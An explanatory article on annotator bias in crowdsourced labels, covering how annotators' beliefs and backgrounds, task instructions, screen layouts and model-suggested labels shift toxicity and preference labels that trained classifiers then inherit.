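# Annotator bias in crowdsourced training labels and how trained models inherit it

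## How people's judgments become training labels

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have judged. A spam filter learns from messages that users marked as spam, a moderation system from comments that paid workers called toxic, and a chatbot partly from pairs of answers in which someone picked the better one. These judgments are called labels, and the people who make them are called annotators. Annotator bias is a systematic, rather than random, shift in labels that depends on who annotates or which social group the example concerns. A model trained on biased labels can repeat the bias on text that no annotator saw.

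Much of the research concerns toxicity, the property of being rude, hateful or abusive. The exact definition varies between labelling tasks, and some tasks hardly define it at all.

### One comment, from task to removal

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as toxic and not toxic. To build one, a developer (the organisation that commissions the labels and trains the model) first writes a task, which consists of a question, a set of permitted answers and some instructions. Each comment sent out for labelling is called an item. For example, an item might be the reply "You're being ridiculous" under a news article.

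The amount of text in each item can also affect the labels. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects for *Data Annotation as Measurement*. One interviewee's team, which looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, switched from labelling sentences to labelling whole exchanges because annotators would then agree more often. As a result, a remark about a woman's sexual wishes that was repeated three times in court counted only once. For the reply under the news article, the same kind of decision determines whether annotators see the comment it answers.

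The developer then sends the items to a labelling platform, a company that recruits annotators and sells their work to developers. The platform shows each item to several people, about three in large projects, according to Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*. These annotators often know little about what the labels are for. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) report in *Whose Ground Truth?* that workers tend to assume the client knows best, so they try to judge unclear cases as the client would. A vote may therefore express the annotator's own view or a guess at the client's.

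Suppose two annotators label an item "toxic" and a third labels it "not toxic". If the developer combines their judgments by majority vote, which is one of several methods, the item is stored as "toxic". This single combined label is called the aggregated label. A dataset that keeps each annotator's judgment is called disaggregated data. Some of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that their items were truly ambiguous but still produced a single label because the next step needed one.

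In training, the classifier receives the text together with the word "toxic", and the training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the stored labels over thousands of items. The dissenting vote is no longer in the data, so the classifier can't learn from it. Finally, a deployer, the organisation that uses the trained model on people, runs the classifier on new comments and removes those that score above some threshold. The developer and deployer can be the same company or two companies with little contact, but the person whose comment is removed deals only with the deployer.

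In a similar process for language models, an annotator sees two answers to the same request and chooses the better one, which gives a preference label. The developer trains a reward model on many of these labels so that it can score answers, then uses the scores to train the language model. A bias would appear in what the language model writes rather than in the removal of a comment.

### Who does the labelling now

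For about two decades, the familiar annotator was a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that opened in 2005 and paid a few cents for a small task. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes relying on it as a full-time job and lists surveys, content moderation and AI training among the work on offer. In August 2026, Amazon announced that it would close the service on 30 September. Amazon claimed in its documentation that the service had more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but The Next Web points out in *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* that this was never a recent count of active workers. The same article names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that now recruit people to train models. Developers can keep training models on a dataset long after its annotators have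 left.

The newer companies sell selected workforces more than open crowds. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). The feature follows a former content marketer it calls Katya. On her first project, nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. On her second, she judged conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. One of the criteria was whether the tone was appropriate, but an annotator in this position may not share the users' sense of appropriate tone.

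bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid end of this workforce as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with a full-time job elsewhere, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. That is a long way from a random draw of the public. For specialised material, developers also hire doctors, lawyers or linguists, and academics often label small datasets themselves or have graduate students do it. Ordinary users contribute too. Anyone who presses "report" under a comment, or marks an email as spam, has labelled an item, without pay and usually without instructions.

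Language models now produce labels as well. Researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues found that models made fewer errors than people, but that the errors were harder to explain. Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that models match human labels on narrow, structured tasks but can fail on subjective ones. Sometimes the developer does not know that a model did the work. A 2023 study cited by The Next Web found that up to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI to complete their tasks. If the developer wanted to know what people prefer, Harvey and colleagues count any machine-made label as a fault, regardless of its content, because the wrong kind of annotator supplied it.

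### Error, disagreement and bias

A two-to-one vote that a comment is toxic can have different causes. The third annotator may have made a careless error, such as clicking the wrong button when tired. She may have read the comment carefully and honestly disagreed on a subjective question, because she considers "You're being ridiculous" ordinary argument. Or the other two may have shown annotator bias, calling the comment toxic because the writer's spelling suggested a particular social group, when they would have accepted the same sentence from anyone else. The stored votes look the same in all three cases. The broader term "label noise" covers any difference between the recorded label and the label taken as correct, whether it is random or tied to a group.

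Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the ingredients formally. They write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the reading of the item that people share, and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's own stable departure from it. The term $\beta_j$ is ambiguity that makes the item hard for everybody, $\rho_i$ is a habit the annotator repeats across items, such as missing sarcasm, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a passing slip. The function $f$ maps these terms to one of the permitted answers. One of their examples of $\delta$ is "You're being ridiculous", which one annotator finds offensive on both occasions and another finds inoffensive on both, and each stands by the answer on later review. "Oh, that's just perfect" illustrates $\beta$ because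 neither annotator can give a consistent answer without context.

This scheme has no separate symbol for social bias. An annotator who is harsh about everything has a large $\rho$ but need not disadvantage any particular group. Social bias arises when the departures $\delta$ vary with the annotator's own group or with the group that the items concern. If nearly all the annotators share a departure, it becomes part of $\mu$, the common reading, and no longer appears as a departure. Even unanimous agreement therefore doesn't rule out bias. Harvey and colleagues make the same point about measurement in general, noting that annotators can agree with one another while all applying the same flawed assumption.

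Careless error is the easiest of the three to isolate, at least in principle, because a developer can give the same annotator the same item twice, and most slips, unlike convictions, will not recur. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25 per cent of the time, so some of the apparent disagreement between annotators comes from individuals being inconsistent with themselves. Harvey and colleagues quote a count showing that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report such a repeat test.

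Another method is to have annotators review one another's answers. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, records several variables for each comment. Annotators at first gave identical answers on 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the variable. After they corrected slips and marked the cases in which both answers were right, the figure was at least 72 per cent for every variable. Most of the remaining disputes were subjective, and each side accepted the other's reading as valid. A detailed scheme leaves more room for two compatible answers than a simple "toxic or not" label does, so this kind of review probably resolves a smaller share of disputes in simpler tasks.

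Neither method catches bias, since a biased annotator can be consistent and sincere. Detecting bias requires comparing labels from different groups of annotators, or labels for items that differ only in the group they concern. Misdiagnosing low agreement also harms workers. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who blamed all low agreement on worker error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, even though withholding pay doesn't fix an ambiguous question.

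### Biased by what standard

Someone who labels a photograph of a tree "strawberry" is clearly wrong, but a toxicity label can be called biased only relative to some standard, and researchers use at least three different standards.

One standard for a correct label is the judgment of the people affected. An in-group annotator belongs to the group that an item is about or aimed at, and Denton and colleagues argue that lived experience can count as expertise, much as medical training does for medical images. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a hostile post about gay people that a mostly straight majority rates "safe". By this standard, that label is wrong however large the majority. But members of a group rarely all agree, and Denton and colleagues concede that the relevant experience does not always follow demographic lines.

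A written labeling policy avoids the question of whose views represent a group. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

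| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The question whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| The question whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group, asked to apply criteria that were not spelled out, was about as divided as the group asked for its feelings. Detailed rules make annotators agree more, and outsiders can read the rules and object to them. But the 0.78 measures how uniformly 20 people applied one view of hate speech, the one the guideline writers chose.

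A third standard is the judgment of a representative public, which treats labelling as an opinion survey. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens of annotators per item, if not hundreds. One study they cite used 641 annotators to label 15 examples. Three votes per comment are far too few. Even with a perfect sample of the public, a majority could outvote the people whom a comment attacks.

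In practice, many developers choose none of these and treat the majority answer of whoever happened to respond as the truth. The choice can change whether errors seem to come from the items or the annotators, as Chew and colleagues found with a dataset in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled each of 500 items and reviewed the answers two months later. Measured against the consensus, errors varied mainly by item (a standard deviation of 0.74 between items and 0.30 between annotators, on the model's scale), and the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. When the same labels were measured against each annotator's own later judgment, errors varied mainly by annotator (0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators) and were slightly less likely on ambiguous items. The ninefold figure partly reflects the method,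 because the measure of ambiguity came from the same annotations, and four annotators per item provide limited evidence for comparing people.

### The false positive rate

The standard also enters the figure that studies of biased classifiers report most often. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a classifier flags as harmful. Suppose a deployer receives 1,000 comments, of which 800 are harmless and 200 toxic, and the classifier flags 160 of the toxic ones and 40 of the harmless ones. The false positive rate is 40 out of 800, or 5 per cent. (The share of flagged comments that are harmless is a different quantity, 40 out of 200, or 20 per cent.)

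The classifier flags 5 per cent of harmless comments overall, but its rate for Group B is three times its rate for Group A. Group A wrote 700 of the harmless comments, and the classifier flags 28 of them, or 4 per cent. Group B wrote 100, and the classifier flags 12, or 12 per cent.

All of this assumes that the harmless comments are known, and in a real test annotators identify them. If the people who label the test comments share the bias of those who labelled the training data, they might call 8 of group B's 12 flagged comments toxic. Those 8 then drop out of the harmless count, and group B's rate falls to 4 out of 92, or 4.3 per cent, almost level with group A's, even though the classifier still flags the same 12 comments.

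## How annotators' identities and beliefs shift their labels

Studies that give the same items to people of different backgrounds find differences between groups, some of them large. Yet a person's race, age or gender does little to predict how that person will label a given comment. Both can be true because a difference too weak to predict one annotator's label can still shift the average label across many annotators.

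### Beliefs about race and the toxicity of posts

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran two experiments with US annotators on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 641 annotators rated the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black (such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white"), five contained swearwords, and five were in African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak. The annotators were 85 per cent white and 13 per cent Black, and 59 per cent were liberal and 29 per cent conservative.

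The annotators rated how offensive and how racist each post was on a five-point scale, then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes. In the one on racist beliefs, they rated how much they agreed with statements such as "Racial minorities are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights". Sap and colleagues averaged each annotator's ratings over the five posts of each type and correlated the averages with the questionnaire scores. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in annotators' average ratings that is associated with the attitude.

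| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | AAE posts: racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | not significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |

Racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in how offensive annotators found the anti-Black posts, and conservative politics for about 14 per cent. Each accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation for the AAE posts, and no attitude or identity predicted how offensive annotators found them. Annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. Sap and colleagues had expected the two groups to rate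 the AAE posts differently too, but found no detectable difference.

The second experiment was closer to an ordinary labelling project. Its 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Conservative annotators now rated AAE posts as more offensive (a coefficient of 0.14) and more racist (0.21). Annotators with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (−0.13) and less racist (−0.19). But politics was no longer significantly related to ratings of anti-Black posts, and neither race nor gender predicted ratings of either type of post.

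This work is usually summarised as showing that conservative annotators underrate the toxicity of anti-Black posts and overrate that of AAE posts. The finding about anti-Black posts comes from the first experiment, and the finding about AAE comes mostly from the second. The AAE posts in the second experiment could contain swearwords and slurs, unlike those in the first. Conservative annotators had rated plain swearing as more offensive in the first experiment (*r* = 0.17), and among AAE posts with one reclaimed slur, the coefficient linking conservatism to racism ratings rose to 0.47. Some of the apparent reaction to the dialect is therefore probably a reaction to particular words. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting annotators who speak AAE, or priming annotators to recognise the dialect, as an earlier experiment did.

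Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. On anti-Black posts, the API's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them. The difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and they call the comparison a pilot.

### Labelling misogyny

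Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) found in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, a study of misogyny, that right-leaning annotators flagged more tweets than left-leaning ones. The study used 140 tweets directed at seven public figures. Three of the researchers, including a specialist in discrimination and speech law, had classed 50 of the tweets as hate speech and 90 as harmless. Each of the 109 annotators then labeled 15 tweets as hate speech or not, and sorted 15 others into five kinds of hate speech or none.

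In the yes-or-no task, left-leaning annotators agreed with the experts on 70 per cent of tweets, right-leaning annotators on 63 per cent and those in the centre on 58 per cent. Right-leaning annotators called 42 per cent of the tweets hate speech, compared with 29 per cent for left-leaning annotators. Annotators higher in benevolent sexism, the view that women are delicate and need men's protection, tended to flag more tweets (*r* = 0.34) and agree less with the experts (*r* = −0.45). Men and women agreed with the experts about equally often, but women flagged more tweets in the yes-or-no task (42 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for men). In *ModelCitizens* (2025), by contrast, out-group annotators rated content about women as more toxic than in-group annotators did.

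In the yes-or-no task, annotators matched the experts about 64 per cent of the time on average, roughly the same as if they had called every tweet harmless. When the task offered five categories, agreement fell to 59 per cent, and annotators flagged half of the harmless tweets, up from 28 per cent. The political gap also widened, with right-leaning annotators flagging 68 per cent of tweets and left-leaning annotators 45 per cent. However, someone who clicks at random among six options will flag five tweets in six, so part of the gap could be due to a difference in effort. The researchers excluded nine people who failed attention checks, but such checks don't catch every careless annotator.

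Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other annotators. Most said they put the task instructions above their own views, since clients can refuse to pay for work they dislike. One annotator with long experience felt secure enough to put his own views first and considered his judgment part of what clients were buying.

### Race, age and gender in POPQUORN

Unlike either of these studies, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) used a sample matched to the US population in sex, age and race. In one part of its dataset, POPQUORN, 262 annotators rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. They gave 13,036 ratings, about 50 per annotator and nine per comment. Pei and Jurgens then compared groups with a regression that held the comment constant.

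Compared with White annotators, Black annotators rated the same comment 0.29 points higher and Hispanic annotators rated it 0.30 points lower. Compared with the youngest adults, people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher and people in their late twenties gave ratings 0.19 points lower. Men's and women's ratings were indistinguishable, but non-binary annotators rated comments 0.24 points lower than men did.

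In another part of the dataset, 506 annotators rated how polite emails were, and Black annotators found the same emails more polite than White or Asian annotators did, so they were not harsher on every task. The influence of demographics also depends on the kind of judgment. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), demographics gave a strong signal, strongest for age, in a large toxicity dataset but only a weak one in ratings of chatbot safety.

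### Why a baseline for each annotator changes the result

The 13,036 POPQUORN ratings are not independent, because one annotator can contribute many of them. If one Black annotator gives high ratings to all 50 comments she sees, a regression that controls only for the comment treats those ratings as 50 separate pieces of evidence that Black annotators rate higher, even though they all come from one person.

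The usual correction is a random intercept for each annotator, which is a personal starting level that the model estimates alongside the group effects. For annotator *i* and item *j*, the rating becomes

$$y_{ij} = \beta g_i + u_i + v_j + e_{ij}$$

where $g_i$ marks whether the annotator belongs to the group, $\beta$ is the group effect, $u_i$ is the annotator's own level, $v_j$ is the level of the item and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. Pei and Jurgens included $v_j$ but not $u_i$. With $u_i$ in the model, a group effect has to stand out against the ordinary differences between one person and another.

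Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, fitted the regression both ways. The estimate for Black annotators, here relative to Asian annotators, hardly changed (0.183 to 0.187), but its standard error grew from 0.045 to 0.160 and its *p*-value rose from 0.00004 to 0.24. Every other significant effect also lost significance.

A standard formula shows how much evidence was lost. If each annotator gives *m* ratings, and a share *q* of the variation left after accounting for the item comes from steady personal levels, then the variance of a group estimate grows by a factor of about

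$$1 + (m-1)q$$

The standard error grew 3.6-fold, so the variance grew about 13-fold. With *m* at 50, that implies a *q* of roughly 0.24. For comparing groups, the 13,036 ratings were equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones.

The corrected estimate has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.13 to 0.50, so the data are consistent both with no difference between the groups and with a difference of half a point on a five-point scale. A study with 262 annotators is small for comparing groups of people, however many ratings each person gives.

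Maurer and colleagues then ran a larger analysis of four datasets of harmful language, with up to 19 annotator characteristics and more than 300 features of the text. Their method pulls weak and uncertain effects towards zero, and they kept an effect only if its 90 per cent interval excluded zero. They analysed two of the datasets in full: POPQUORN, and Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of social media comments rated by 1,385 annotators. No annotator characteristic met this threshold on its own in either dataset.

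The effects that survived were mostly features of the wording, along with some interactions. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised ratings more among older annotators. In Measuring Hate Speech, ratings fell with age among conservatives and rose with age among liberals, so an analysis of age alone would average out the two effects. Another surviving interaction came from how the comments were assigned, because Hindu annotators happened to receive many of the comments full of slang and misspellings and rated most of those as not hateful.

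Maurer and colleagues analysed the other two datasets in parts because of limited computing power. They randomly split the annotators in D3CODE, a dataset of toxicity ratings from 21 countries, into halves. A moral concern for protecting vulnerable people was one characteristic that survived in both halves. In three samples from the fourth dataset, the only characteristics that survived every time were opinions about the comment itself, such as whether a site should remove it, which are nearly the same as the label.

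Maurer and colleagues describe their approach as conservative, and it could easily miss a real but modest group effect. Still, such tests seem to detect effects of beliefs more often than effects of demographics. Sap and colleagues' second experiment also modelled each annotator's own rating level, and political conservatism and racist beliefs still affected some ratings, while race and gender had no effect.

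### How a weak predictor can tilt a dataset

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much of the disagreement over the same item any one demographic attribute explains. The most any attribute explained was 6.2 per cent in D3CODE, 2.6 per cent in POPQUORN and 1.7 per cent in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Overall agreement was between 63 and 71 per cent, and two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Demographics also explained little of the variation in labels for sexist tweets in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), where differences between the tweets accounted for 92 per cent, leaving 8 per cent for demographics and everything else.

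Wang and colleagues divide each judgment into three parts. With *i* for the annotator and *j* for the item, as before, their scheme is

$$y_{ij} = c_j + d_j(z_i) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The judgment $y_{ij}$ is 1 for "offensive" and 0 otherwise. The baseline $c_j$ is the share of a broad public that would call the item offensive. The term $d_j(z_i)$ is the shift associated with the annotator's demographic profile $z_i$, and it can vary by item. The residual $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the part of the annotator's answer that the profile does not predict, and it averages zero.

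Now average the judgments of *n* annotators. If their residuals are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of the residuals has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by $n^2$, so

$$\bar{y}_j = c_j + \bar{d}_j + \bar{\varepsilon}_j, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar{\varepsilon}_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding annotators shrinks the residual but not the demographic term, because $\bar{d}_j$ is the average shift among the people who did the labelling. If they all share a profile, that term stays at full size however many annotators there are.

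A hypothetical example shows how group membership can be a weak predictor of individual votes and still change a dataset's labels. Suppose the public consists of two equally large groups, and 62 per cent of group A and 38 per cent of group B would call certain comments toxic. The overall vote is evenly split, so its variance is 0.25. Each group lies 0.12 from the overall mean, so group membership accounts for 0.12² = 0.0144 of that variance, or just under 6 per cent, which is close to the highest share that Wang and colleagues found. Guessing a person's vote from their group would succeed 62 per cent of the time instead of 50. But if a developer collected one vote on each of 1,000 such comments, each from a different person, about 620 comments would be labelled "toxic" if everyone came from group A and about 380 if everyone came from group B, give or take 15 or so.

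Real pools are mixed, so the tilt depends on how far the pool departs from the public. If group *g* makes up a share $w_g$ of the annotators and $\pi_g$ of the public, and its members shift by $d_{jg}$ on item *j*, the expected tilt is

$$\sum_g (w_g - \pi_g)\, d_{jg}$$

If 80 per cent of the annotators are from group A, this comes to 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 7 percentage points. If the pool mirrors the public, the expected tilt in its averages is zero, however sharply the groups disagree.

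In this argument, *n* is the number of annotators. Collecting more labels from the same annotator doesn't average out that person's consistent strictness, so 1,000 labels from ten people average over only ten people's habits. The shift can also change direction between items. Wang and colleagues note that annotators from Japan are generally less likely to call a text offensive, but they give an example of a Japanese annotator who objected to a post on a historically sensitive topic that most others accepted. When shifts vary this way, the overall share of toxic labels may look fine while the labels on certain topics are skewed.

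The same arithmetic casts doubt on Pei and Jurgens' inference that the people who first rated POPQUORN's comments, for an earlier project, were probably White. They based this on the earlier offensiveness scores, which correlated at 0.66 with White annotators' average ratings in POPQUORN but at only about 0.4 with Black and Asian annotators' averages. But with nine annotators per comment in a sample that mirrors the US population, the White average rests on several people and the Black average on about one. Averages from so few people are noisy and would correlate less with any set of scores, regardless of who produced them.

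Wang and colleagues also tested whether demographic profiles help language models predict labels. They prompted nine models with the text alone, with the text and an annotator's profile, or with the text, the profile and an instruction to reason about how that annotator's background bears on the text. They scored predictions of individual votes by balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance. They used mean squared error, for which lower is better, to score predictions of the share of a group or of all annotators who found an item offensive.

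| What the prompted models predicted | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's vote (balanced accuracy) | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| A group's average (squared error) | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| All annotators' average (squared error) | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

In four models that the researchers trained for the task, profiles with reasoning made individual predictions slightly worse, from 0.583 to 0.565, but cut the error for the whole pool by about a third, from 0.120 to 0.075.

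Some of this gain is probably mechanical. A model that sees only the text gets the same input for every annotator, so its average answer tends to be 0 or 1, while varied profiles produce varied answers. The models' direct estimates of how many people would find an item offensive give a fairer comparison. Profiles and reasoning reduced the prompted models' error on these estimates from 0.065 to 0.050, a smaller but still real improvement. The models were much less successful at predicting which group would react unusually to which item, with a best result less than four percentage points above chance.

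### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from the average behavior of their group. Even if white annotators label African American English as toxic more often than others do, a particular white annotator may not. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators to test whether group membership helps a model predict individual annotators' labels.

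The researchers' basic model had a shared component that processed the text and a separate output layer for each annotator. A second version added a layer shared by all annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third replaced these groups with random groups of the same sizes. The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which combines missed and mistaken detections and here runs from 0 to 100. For women, the basic model scored 62.2, the version with real gender groups 62.3 and the one with random groups 62.4. None of the differences was significant for any group.

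This was a demanding test of whether demographics help, because the model had already learned from about 22 labels by each annotator. Once a developer knows how someone has labelled other comments, knowing that she is a woman adds little. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that the group average might still be a useful first guess for an annotator whose labels the model hasn't seen. They also note that they did not study aggregated labels.

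The claim that a pool drawn mostly from group A will produce more "toxic" labels is about an average, so it can be true even if many members of group A vote the other way. Making this claim does not commit the ecological fallacy. Wang and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of concluding from poor predictions of individuals that it does not matter who is in the pool.

But the reply shows only that small group differences can skew a dataset. Whether they have skewed a particular one depends on who labelled it and how large the differences are. In POPQUORN, the difference by race is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Developers often don't record who the annotators were. Pei and Jurgens cite a review of 63 datasets of offensive language, of which only 12 came with detailed information about the annotators.

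## How instructions, worker screening and majority voting set the final label

The same people labeling the same comments can produce different final labels, depending on how the developer words the question, lays out the screen, decides whose answers to discard and combines the remaining votes.

### Questions, definitions and examples

Many annotation instructions are unclear or incomplete. Ruan and colleagues, cited in *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, analysed human-evaluation guidelines from major language-processing venues. They found at least one of eight weaknesses, such as ambiguous definitions, unclear scales or missing edge cases, in 77 per cent of them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chatbot safety. Many datasets show annotators a user's request and the model's reply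 but store only one label. An annotator who sees a dangerous request followed by a sensible refusal may answer "unsafe" because of the request. At the other extreme, Röttger and colleagues note that leaked guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages.

Workers can give different labels when a clear question is replaced by one that seems equivalent. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four simple codes of conduct, including one for comments in an online forum. For each code they collected 2,000 images or short texts and created two versions of the labeling task, with 20 Mechanical Turk workers judging each item in each version. In one version, workers read the code and said whether the item broke it. In the other, they never saw the code and said whether each of three features was present. The researchers then counted a violation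 if a worker reported any of the three.

Asking about features produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for forum comments and between 15 and 20 points for school meals and pets. Workers who only looked for features also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than workers who judged the rule, so the gap isn't due only to their having three chances to trigger a violation. Telling them what kind of judgment the features were for did not remove the difference. A deployer that removes comments based on feature labels will therefore probably remove some that annotators would have allowed if asked directly whether the comments broke the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues name Perspective API as one system that relies on such labels.

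Examples in the instructions also influence annotators. The most direct evidence comes from a related task, in which annotators write questions for testing language models instead of labelling existing text. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions for 14 such datasets and identified the most common word pattern among the examples in each. On average, the pattern appeared in 73 per cent of the examples and about 60 per cent of the questions annotators then wrote. In a set of questions about the duration of events, every example used "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the collected questions. For two datasets, the paper also compared questions from annotators who had and had not seen examples, and the pattern was much rarer without examples.

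Copying a phrase is easier than adopting a judgment, so these percentages may not carry over to labelling. But a labelling example also shows annotators which answer the developer considers right. The tutorial in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) included a cheerful tweet about getting an apartment, in which the writer calls the reader "bitch", and classed it as offensive language. If an annotator whose friends talk that way follows the tutorial, her label will reflect the developer's view of their speech, and the annotators will appear to agree.

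### Screen layout and the order of questions

The tutorial was part of an experiment on screen layout. Kern and colleagues had 917 US annotators label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts, all with the same definitions. For each layout, three of its annotators labelled every tweet.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
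|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both types, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both categories together may have made them worry about the boundary between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The effect of question order also varies between studies. Asking about hate speech first rather than second raised the share labelled as hate speech by 1.4 percentage points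 in this experiment, but by about 7 points (from 39.3 to 46.6 per cent) in an earlier one that Kern and colleagues cite.

The layouts changed the share of tweets labeled offensive by up to 7.4 points, about as much as the skewed annotator pool in the previous section's example. However, Kern and colleagues did not test whether the layout affected some annotators, or tweets about some groups, more than others. Without such a difference, the change is label noise rather than annotator bias. The effect on trained models was modest. Classifiers trained on the single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.772 for offensive language, compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the other layouts.

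### Labels that a machine suggests

Some annotators now accept or correct labels proposed by a model instead of labeling from scratch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this checking. They showed 2,784 annotators ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted by an AI. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them.

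A random half of the annotators had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They made fewer corrections and let more errors through, as the researchers had predicted. But they rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66. That difference disappeared when other factors were held constant. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor a run of good or bad suggestions at the start had a meaningful effect. Among the 1,230 annotators who had completed a survey a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI caught more errors.

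Annotators caught 82 per cent of the misspelt figures but only 31 per cent of the errors that required an understanding of the task's rules. Judging toxicity is more like finding the second kind of error, and often there is no correct answer to look up.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a more subjective task, tagging quotes from community conversations with themes. In the main experiment, annotators tagged 200 quotes about Covid and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Some worked unaided, and others saw tags suggested by GPT-4, a model from 2023, with five annotators per quote in each condition. The share of GPT-4's tags that at least three of the five annotators chose rose from 40 per cent without suggestions to between 81 and 87 per cent with them, depending on how the screen presented them. The share that all five chose rose from 8 per cent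 to as much as 38 per cent, with the largest increase when the screen highlighted the tags in advance. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, unaided annotators applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while annotators who saw text suggestions applied it to 19. GPT-4 also appeared more accurate when the researchers scored it against the labels of people who had seen its answers. Its average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

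The extra agreement, which a developer would normally find reassuring, came from showing everyone the same suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues did not study toxicity or compare social groups. But if a suggesting model tended to flag a particular dialect, several annotators could approve the same mistake, and a vote among them would not remove it.

### Screening out careless workers

Developers also try to remove annotators who answer carelessly or at random. They can use attention checks or response times, but many look only at the labels and drop people whose answers seem unusual. On a subjective task, this can also remove honest annotators who hold a minority view.

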